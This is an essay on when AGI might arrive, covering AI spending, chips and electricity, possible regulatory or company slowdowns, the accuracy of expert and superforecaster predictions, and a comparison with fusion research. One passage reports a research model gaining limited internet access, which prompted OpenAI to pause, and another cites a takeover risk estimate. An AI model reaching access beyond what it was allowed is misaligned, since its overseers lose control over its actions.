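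Human review is another bottleneck. Suppose a programmer used to spend 10% of the week checking colleagues' code. If the amount of code grew eightfold, as it did at Anthropic, checking it just as carefully would take 80% of the week. In practice, people have to review less carefully, hand some checking to AI or leave code waiting.

AI reviewers could remove much of this burden. If they reviewed three-quarters of the code in the example, human review would fall to 20% of the week. They should do better on code than the AI judge did on freelance projects, because automated tests catch many programming errors. People would still have to decide whether the code does what the company needs, which is harder to delegate.

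### Money, chips and electricity

The growth in AI depends on very high spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion in capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025. If spending kept growing by 80% a year, it would reach $4.3 trillion in 2029, about a seventh of the current US economy. Spending growth will therefore almost certainly slow before 2030, even if AI remains profitable.

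The AI build-out could also slow abruptly. It has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investment, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England has warned that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place is more likely to spread, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

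OpenAI and Anthropic would be particularly exposed. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that they account for about a third of the computing power coming online this year. If their revenue fell short of expectations, the companies building data centres for them would have a reason to stop building.

Todd's breakdown of the growth in effective compute gives a rough idea of how much a fall in funding would matter. The table shows when AI would reach an 80% horizon of one working year on METR's software tasks if time horizons lengthened in step with effective compute and doubled every four months until the end of 2027.

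| After the end of 2027 | One-year horizon |
|---|---|
| Spending on training keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | May 2029 |
| Spending stops growing | March 2030 |
| Spending halves in 2028, then stays level | August 2030 |
| Spending stops growing, and algorithms improve twofold a year instead of threefold | December 2030 |

A drop in funding would therefore delay this milestone by roughly one or two years. The last row is more realistic than the second because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. The delay would be longer if a crash drove companies out of business or if AGI requires much more than a one-year time horizon on software tasks.

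Chips and electricity could cause a slowdown even if funding continued. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing power has increased a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Part of this increase was a one-off gain from factories switching from other chips to AI chips. If training compute quadruples each year and chips do 30% more work per unit of energy each year, the electricity needed for training roughly triples annually. At that rate, a company that used 1 gigawatt for training at the end of 2026 would need almost 30 by the end of 2029.

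The best reply is that revenue from better AI could fund its expansion. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that if one leading chip could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the market price at the time, according to Clark. Investors would then have a strong reason to build more factories and power stations. But the price of such work would fall as the supply grew, and new factories take years to build. AI also has to become that capable before investors lose patience.

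### If companies or governments slow down

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Paul Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks developers should probably slow down now. He believes building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry roughly even odds of an AI takeover (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

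Amodei made more detailed proposals in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five requirements for legislation, as Zvi notes in *AI #197*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

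That wait would slow AI progress more if progress was already fast. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months and did nothing useful during the wait, each generation would take eight or nine months instead, and three years of progress would take four to four and a half. If automated research had cut the time between models to one month, a 90-day wait would make progress four times slower. The rule would therefore most affect the scenarios with the earliest dates for AGI.

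OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. The pauses lasted less than a month in total, so they barely affect a forecast for 2030. But they show that a company will interrupt its work after a serious incident, and a worse incident could lead to a longer pause.

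Governments could go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists among its references. But strict limits face powerful opposition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed even Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. An American law would also do little to slow Chinese developers unless China agreed to similar limits.

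Many forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, leave all of this out. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi would be surprised not to see something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". Zvi adds that collective action would lengthen these timelines. To turn such a forecast into a prediction of what will actually happen, let *s* be the chance of a serious slowdown. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then

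(1 − *s*) × P(AGI without a slowdown) + *s* × P(AGI with a slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 48% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2).

Even this is too high if rapid progress makes a slowdown more likely. Suppose the forecaster's 60% is the average of two equally likely cases, a fast one with a 90% chance of AGI by 2030 and a slow one with a 30% chance. In either case, a slowdown would cut that chance by two-thirds. If a slowdown is 50% likely in the fast case but only 10% likely in the slow one, its average probability is still 30%, but the overall chance of AGI by 2030 falls to 44%.

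## What do independent forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

Most independent forecasters expect AGI later than the company leaders do. Answers from an expert panel in spring 2026 imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect it sooner, with even odds by 2033. However, experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress since 2022, sometimes by a wide margin. The AI Futures Project overestimated progress in its scenario *AI 2027*, although by its own reckoning the error was fairly small.

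### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a fixed group of forecasters every month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The experts who took part in late summer 2025 were 97 policy researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, according to the panel's *Wave 2* (2025). The Institute also surveyed 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public.

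The panel answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists under the Institute's strict definition. The headline median of 2050 applies only if this happens, so the overall chance for each date is lower.

| By | Chance, assuming AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
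| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these approximate figures, AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives no separate figure for 2030 in its summary. If the 20% chance by 2039 were spread evenly from the survey to 2039, about 7 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. The panel's answers imply that the chance per year rises slightly over time, so the panel would probably put the chance by the end of 2030 below 7%.

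The panel also gave these answers seven months ago, before AI solved a Millennium problem in September and before METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

### Shorter forecasts, looser definitions

In early 2026, the combined predictions of nearly 2,000 Metaculus users put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2020, the site's median prediction put AGI about 50 years away.

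TechBullion doesn't say which Metaculus question these figures answer. The site's best-known question on general AI requires one system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. This standard is stricter than the Institute's because it includes a robotic task, but it is much looser in other ways, since the system doesn't have to match professionals in every occupation or meet a limit on cost. TechBullion is also not very reliable. It gives the median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers as 2040, but the actual figure was 2047.

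*My AI Opinions*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This explains part of the difference from the expert panel, because the Institute's definition also requires AI to be able to do the remaining 10%.

Small changes in wording can move expert forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, some AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their median answer was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second date should not have been later than the first.

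The researchers' median date has also moved, from 2061 in a study published in 2018 to 2047 in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes the earlier date and asks whether the change reflects real evidence or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Habit alone can't explain the change, because if people always said "in 43 years", the date would have moved five years later, but it moved 14 years earlier. However, 2047 was 24 years away, which is within the habitual range, so habit may have influenced the new date.

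Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares the company's staff with the American public. In August, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. But a Nobel-level discovery is a much narrower achievement than AGI, so someone could expect AI to be capable of one by 2030 without expecting AGI by then.

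### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and other subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

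Four of these concerned AI, three on benchmarks and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities forecasters had given to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
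| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four surprises, all in the same direction, were not four separate mistakes, because general progress in language models drove all of them. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' answers would have implied about 3 chances in 100,000 of seeing all four. If the outcomes were bound to happen together or not at all, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest probability the superforecasters gave to any of the four. Even on that assumption the forecasts did poorly, but much less so than if the outcomes had been independent.

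Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

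Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the extended trend.

One of the tournament's questions is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

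### More recent forecasts

The panel's later forecasts have mostly been too low as well. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to both forecasts. This was on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

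The experts seem to have relied on an outdated trend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run rate from 2019. Since 2024 the horizon had been doubling about every four months, a pace that would have taken it to more than 6 hours by the end of December.

Experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an 8-hour horizon, while superforecasters gave 2028. GPT-6 Astra's horizon may already have been close to 8 hours in September 2026. For the horizon to reach 8 hours only in 2030, its growth would have had to slow to about one doubling every three years after 2026. Many panelists probably answered the two questions without checking whether their answers were consistent.

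Experts' forecasts were even further off for a test of hard programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader of the Institute's article pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, which makes GPT-5.2's jump less dramatic.

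Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium problems was about 2054. In late summer 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027, but AI solved one in September 2026.

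Some of the panel's low figures were based more on the prize's rules than on views about AI. Several panelists noted that at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible. Others gave reasons that turned out to be wrong, such as that current models could not do creative mathematics or that the problems would need an entirely new type of AI.

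Forecasters did better on AI's wider effects. Todd points out that most correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. They expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They were further off on revenue. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

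People who already expected rapid AI progress predicted 2025's progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded 421 people whom the website AI Digest recruited, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
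|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

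The benchmark forecasts were good, but some participants answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so a forecast of 40% was less bold than it looks. Even this optimistic group underestimated revenue by almost half.

### Criticism of the panel's questions

In its first survey, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. But it had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that this percentage is different from the probability of the scenario.

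Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. The panelist expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The panelist therefore expects 26% of colleagues to choose "rapid" (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), which is higher than the panelist's own probability. A panelist who expected colleagues to be wrong more often would give a different answer. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so we can't be sure what the average of 23% means.

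The Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the Institute defended asking about votes, saying that researchers can check a vote in 2030 but can't objectively score an opinion about how fast progress was. He also said the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted both points but recommended also asking people directly for their own probabilities.

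The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake because forecasters estimate the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, not the size of the vote. Their estimates still combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel's judgement.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected that even the slow scenario, which included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, was too ambitious and could have pulled people's answers upwards. Bouchard put the chance of such a scenario by 2030 at well under 0.1%. Anchoring is a reasonable concern, but the panel's later errors suggest that it still underestimated progress. By November 2026, agents had already completed 41% of one set of freelance projects to a professional standard.

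In February 2026 the Institute's summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group" about AI forecasting, because they expected AI to beat their benchmark score by 2028. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the summary left out an important caveat from the full report. Many respondents thought that such a win would be weak evidence of real forecasting ability, since the test favours questions with plenty of data. The criticism of the summary was fair, but the forecast was again too slow. By November 2026 AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

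### AI 2027 erred in the other direction

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027 and becoming superintelligent during that year. In February 2026, its authors compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the figure at 70 to 90%.

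If progress runs at a constant fraction of the pace the scenario predicts, the wait for each event equals the scenario's wait divided by that fraction. At 65% of the predicted pace, automated coding would arrive after about 32 months instead of 21.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
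| 70% | Autumn 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Assuming a constant pace may be too optimistic. In February the AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved its dates for the 65% case to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Since METR's November report, the project has expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, close to the original scenario.

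The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on several choices. Averaging the grades by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or more. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of one trajectory from their model, but at 66% of the pace of the trajectory they originally published, which contained an error. They also gave themselves a lower grade on how much AI speeds up research, after METR's 2025 experiment led them to lower their estimate of the starting point. One of them later said this was "arguably" too harsh.

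The authors don't seem to have graded themselves generously, since they chose the lower average as their headline figure. They also published every prediction and its grade in a spreadsheet, so critics could redo the grading. Some of the misses were large. The scenario had the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario underestimated revenue, expecting the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

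The predictions graded so far are the easier ones, mostly extending trends in test scores, spending and revenue. An accurate forecast of 2025 revenue is little help in judging the scenario's most important claim, which is that AI will take over AI research and then accelerate it enormously.

### Why forecasters disagree so much

Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, then adjust a little for the case at hand. This works well in politics, where most years resemble the previous one. The method gives a low chance of solving a Millennium problem, about 4% a year, because mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 25 years. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year.

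Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be a field where this method does worse than reasoning from a big idea, in this case that more computing power keeps producing better models. Some forecasting researchers disagree, regarding the record since 2022 as one large mistake that affected many questions, and expect forecasts to look better later. That defence is weaker now than it was in 2025, because forecasters have since seen the earlier results and their new predictions were also too low.

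Forecasts also go wrong when people expect scores to rise by the same number of points each year. Todd admits he underestimated scores because he didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10% three years later, while doubling it each year gives 32%. Adding two points a year becomes inaccurate much sooner than doubling, though doubling must also fail eventually as scores approach 100%.

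Company staff have seen things outsiders haven't, including unreleased models and new training methods. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join an AI company, and many employees own shares in one. The Anthropic survey can't show how much each of these affects employees' forecasts. The expert panel doesn't help much either, because its industry group covers far more than the leading AI companies. On the Millennium question, that group gave much the same answers as the economists and policy researchers.

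Superforecasters have revised their forecasts more than the experts have. In 2022 they were far more sceptical than the experts about AGI by 2030, but by spring 2026 their median dates for AGI and for an 8-hour time horizon were earlier than the experts'. The Institute also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

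Opinions about AI can swing much more than the measured trend in its capabilities. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the mood reversed just as he finished a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened. Better agents did make AI more useful, but the Epoch Capabilities Index had been climbing at roughly the same rate since September 2024.

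### Do short-range results tell us who is right about AGI?

So far, accuracy on short-range questions is little guide to who is right in the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views about the chance of catastrophe this century. Among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

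Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to progress towards human-level AI than Lifland does. No benchmark result could settle that disagreement, but AI success on long, messy jobs inside companies would be better evidence.

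Researchers also have very little data on forecasts that look decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten mentions only one study, of 25-year forecasts. The Institute's tournament will provide more evidence when its next set of questions comes due in 2030, too late to help anyone judge whether AGI will arrive by then.

The panel's errors are still a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does. In its time-horizon forecast, it assumed a doubling time almost twice as long as the real one. If it has also overestimated the wait for AGI by a factor of two, AGI would become more likely than not by about 2042 instead of 2057. To move that date to the end of 2030, the panel's estimate of the wait would have to be nearly seven times too long. The panel has made an error that large on a programming test, where AI reached within weeks a score that the median expert had expected to take five years, but the test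 had only 15 problems.

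## How far does the record of fusion carry over to AGI?

Fusion's history is a good reason to distrust the dates that AI companies announce, but a weak reason to think AGI is decades away. Leaders in both industries have to raise money, and people in both mistake laboratory results for finished products. But AI companies can test ideas much faster, have far more money and already have something to sell. The most worrying parallel, though a less familiar one, is that fusion also improved exponentially for decades, until the next step needed a machine that no country would pay for alone.

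### How people use the comparison

The joke that fusion is always decades away doesn't literally fit AI, though sceptics usually borrow it. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) applied it to AGI, and Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to stay that far off for good. The expected date for fusion kept moving later for decades, whereas AI researchers' median date for machines that beat people at every task moved 14 years earlier between surveys in 2016 and 2023. Counting the seven years that passed between the surveys, their expected wait shrank by 21 years.

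*AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* argues that AGI should take at least as long as fusion because physicists know the laws that govern fusion, while nobody has an equivalent theory of AGI. One reader replied that experts have consistently underestimated how long fusion would take and overestimated how long AI would take. The author answered that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century.

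Physicists can calculate roughly how large a tokamak has to be, but nobody can make a similar calculation for AGI. AGI could need far more than today's systems or only a little more, so the lack of a theory doesn't clearly support either short or long timelines.

| Feature of fusion | Does AI share it? | Does this favour scepticism about AGI by 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| People raising money set the dates | Yes | Yes, about announced dates |
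| Companies reword milestones | Yes | Yes, about announcements |
| People mistake laboratory successes for products | Yes, but the gap is smaller | Somewhat |
| Integration is harder than the first success | Probably | Yes, if AGI has to do every job |
| Each trial takes years | No | No |
| Nothing to sell until the end | No | No |
| Money was short for decades | No | No, while funding lasts |
| A meter can settle whether it works | No | It makes claims harder to refute |
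| The technology can't speed up its own development | No | No |

### What the two industries share

Fusion startups struggle to raise money unless they can offer investors a clear route to revenue, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Rivalry probably explains less of their optimism than the need for funding does. *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (Heninger, 2025) describes an unusually cooperative industry, in which Commonwealth Fusion Systems supplies its most important magnet material to other fusion companies. AI companies also need investors, and they talk openly about beating each other, so they have at least as much reason to name an early date.

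Both industries have also made their milestones easier to reach. Helion replaced its goal of net electricity with "electricity from fusion", and Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. Huang's example was an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

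The National Ignition Facility's success in 2022 shows how far a laboratory result can be from a product. The reaction released 3.15 MJ, more than the lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers used about 422 MJ of electricity. The record shot of April 2025 released 8.6 MJ, still only about 2% of that electricity. AI has a similar but smaller gap. GPT-6 Astra can often complete software tasks that take a person a week, yet it managed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. An AI that completes a fifth of projects is already useful, unlike a power station that returns 2% of the electricity it uses.

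The final stages of fusion look especially slow. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times he was confident a pilot plant could make net electricity by the late 2030s. But he expects early plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around mid-century. One reason is the shortage of tritium fuel. *Review of commercial nuclear fusion projects* (2023) puts the world's tritium reserves at 30 to 40 kg, while a large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would burn about 170 kg a year. Such a reactor would use up the reserves in two or three months, so it would have to make its own tritium, which engineers have demonstrated only in laboratories.

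AI also faces a slow last stage, but much of it would come after AGI. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that businesses will take decades to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity and computers. That could delay AGI's economic effects without delaying AGI. Reaching AGI does require a single system that combines all the necessary skills and uses them reliably.

### Where AI has the advantage

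How quickly a field can run trials may matter most. Turchi recalls that people used to make the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Engineers could build and test those engines quickly and often, but useful fusion machines may be too large and expensive for that. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded in 2018, has not yet switched on its first complete machine. AI companies, by contrast, train a new model in months and run many smaller experiments in between.

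But this advantage has been shrinking. Epoch AI found that the time leading companies spend training a model has grown about 40% a year since 2020. It estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that companies will reach this limit around 2027. AI also loses its advantage on work whose results take a long time to appear.

AI also has products that more than a billion people use, and the leading developers earn about $100 billion a year. No fusion plant has ever sold power. A commenter on Heninger's article argued that fusion hasn't had its "GPT-3 moment", meaning a result like OpenAI's 2020 language model that convinces people the technology works. The commenter's test for fusion was an energy surplus after counting every input. Sales help AI companies pay for the next model and learn where the current one fails, but revenue alone is weak evidence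 that AGI is near.

AI is far better funded than fusion. Private fusion companies had raised a total of $15 billion by September 2025, according to figures from an EU body that Booth cites. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it would spend the fusion total in about four and a half months. Fusion's long delays are partly due to small budgets, so a well-funded technology would probably be less late. AI companies will also be less able to blame a lack of money if they miss their dates.

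Finally, AI can help to build better AI, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests it already does. A fusion plant can't help to build a better fusion plant in this way, since the electricity needed to design and build the next one could come from any source. The usual objection is that AI research would run short of computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, calls this one of the strongest objections but rejects it. AI might speed up fusion as well. Nuno Loureiro, then head of MIT's fusion centre, told Booth that AI had made some very hard problems in plasma physics more accessible.

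### A target that people can't agree on

Instruments can show whether a fusion machine makes net electricity, if the company allows the measurement, but there is no such test for AGI. *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded. The essay argues that no particular level of AI ability is especially significant, so people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

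This makes "AGI by 2030" harder to refute than Helion's target of net electricity in 2024, which the company plainly missed. It also lets sceptics keep denying that AGI has arrived after an AI has met a reasonable definition. In January 2026 Hassabis said AGI needed every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, and physical skill as well. Marcus (2026) endorses that definition in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and rules out AGI this decade. When Greg Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there" in 2026, he meant an AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. People using these two definitions could agree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

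### Fusion's progress was exponential too

People often contrast fusion's standstill with AI's steady improvement, but fusion once had an impressive trend of its own. Physicists track it with the triple product:

density × temperature × confinement time

Higher density brings more nuclei close together, and higher temperature makes them collide hard enough to fuse. Confinement time is roughly how long the plasma keeps its heat. In 1969 the Soviet tokamak T-3 held 2.25 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre at 0.3 keV (about 3.5 million degrees Celsius) with a confinement time of 0.003 seconds. Multiplying the density, the temperature in keV and the confinement time gives 2.0 × 10¹⁶.

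The values below come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025). The last column gives the triple product's average doubling time since the row above.

| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | |
| PLT | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 year |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 years |
| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 years |
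| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 14 years |

The triple product rose almost 40,000-fold in 26 years, and no tokamak has since beaten TFTR's record. Heninger calculates in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022) that the trend would have produced a commercial reactor in 2005 if it had continued. The trend stopped because larger plasmas hold their heat for longer, and by about 2000 physicists had done nearly all they could with medium-sized machines. The next step was ITER, a larger machine that took an international coalition to fund.

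Forecasters had some warning before the fusion record stopped rising, because its doubling time had already lengthened from one year to four. A forecaster who looked only at the average since 1969 would have been much too optimistic. The doubling time of METR's time horizons, by contrast, has so far become shorter.

Even a good measure like the triple product can mislead. TFTR's record shot had a scientific gain (Q) of only 0.16, while the British tokamak JET reached 0.63 in 1997 with a lower triple product. TFTR's plasma was hotter than it needed to be, and extra heat can't simply make up for low density or short confinement. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) warns that economics and social acceptance matter as much as energy gain for a commercial plant. Likewise, the AI system with the highest benchmark score isn't necessarily the best at a job.

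Fusion as a whole also progressed. The National Ignition Facility's gain rose from about 0.01 in 2013 to 4.13 in April 2025. A new superconducting tape offered a way to build smaller tokamaks. According to Heninger, it allows magnetic fields twice as strong as ITER's, which cuts the volume a reactor needs by a factor of eight. Wurzel and Hsu project values for SPARC that multiply to about 6.2 × 10²¹, close to ITER's, though SPARC is much smaller.

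Knowing why progress had stalled didn't make the timing easy to predict. In his 2022 review, Heninger gave ITER a 50% chance of "getting fusion", meaning Q above 5, by 2035. ITER now plans to start using the fuel this requires, deuterium and tritium, in 2039. He also gave SPARC a 30% chance of reaching that level by 2025, but it didn't.

### What would stop AI in the same way?

The closest equivalent would be a model so expensive to train that no company would pay for it until the previous model had made enough money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the pressure to wait is already growing. Larger projects take longer to finish, and with so much money at stake, investors will want to see returns from one step before funding the next.

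AI would probably slow down more gently than fusion did, because companies can expand computing power in stages. A partly built data centre can train smaller models or serve customers, while a tokamak produces nothing until it is complete. For example, if training compute grows fourfold a year and longer training runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth would fall to about 2.9-fold once runs stop getting longer. A hundredfold increase would then take 4.4 years instead of 3.3. Companies could avoid some of that delay by using more chips, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that growth in the chip supply has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since surging in 2023.

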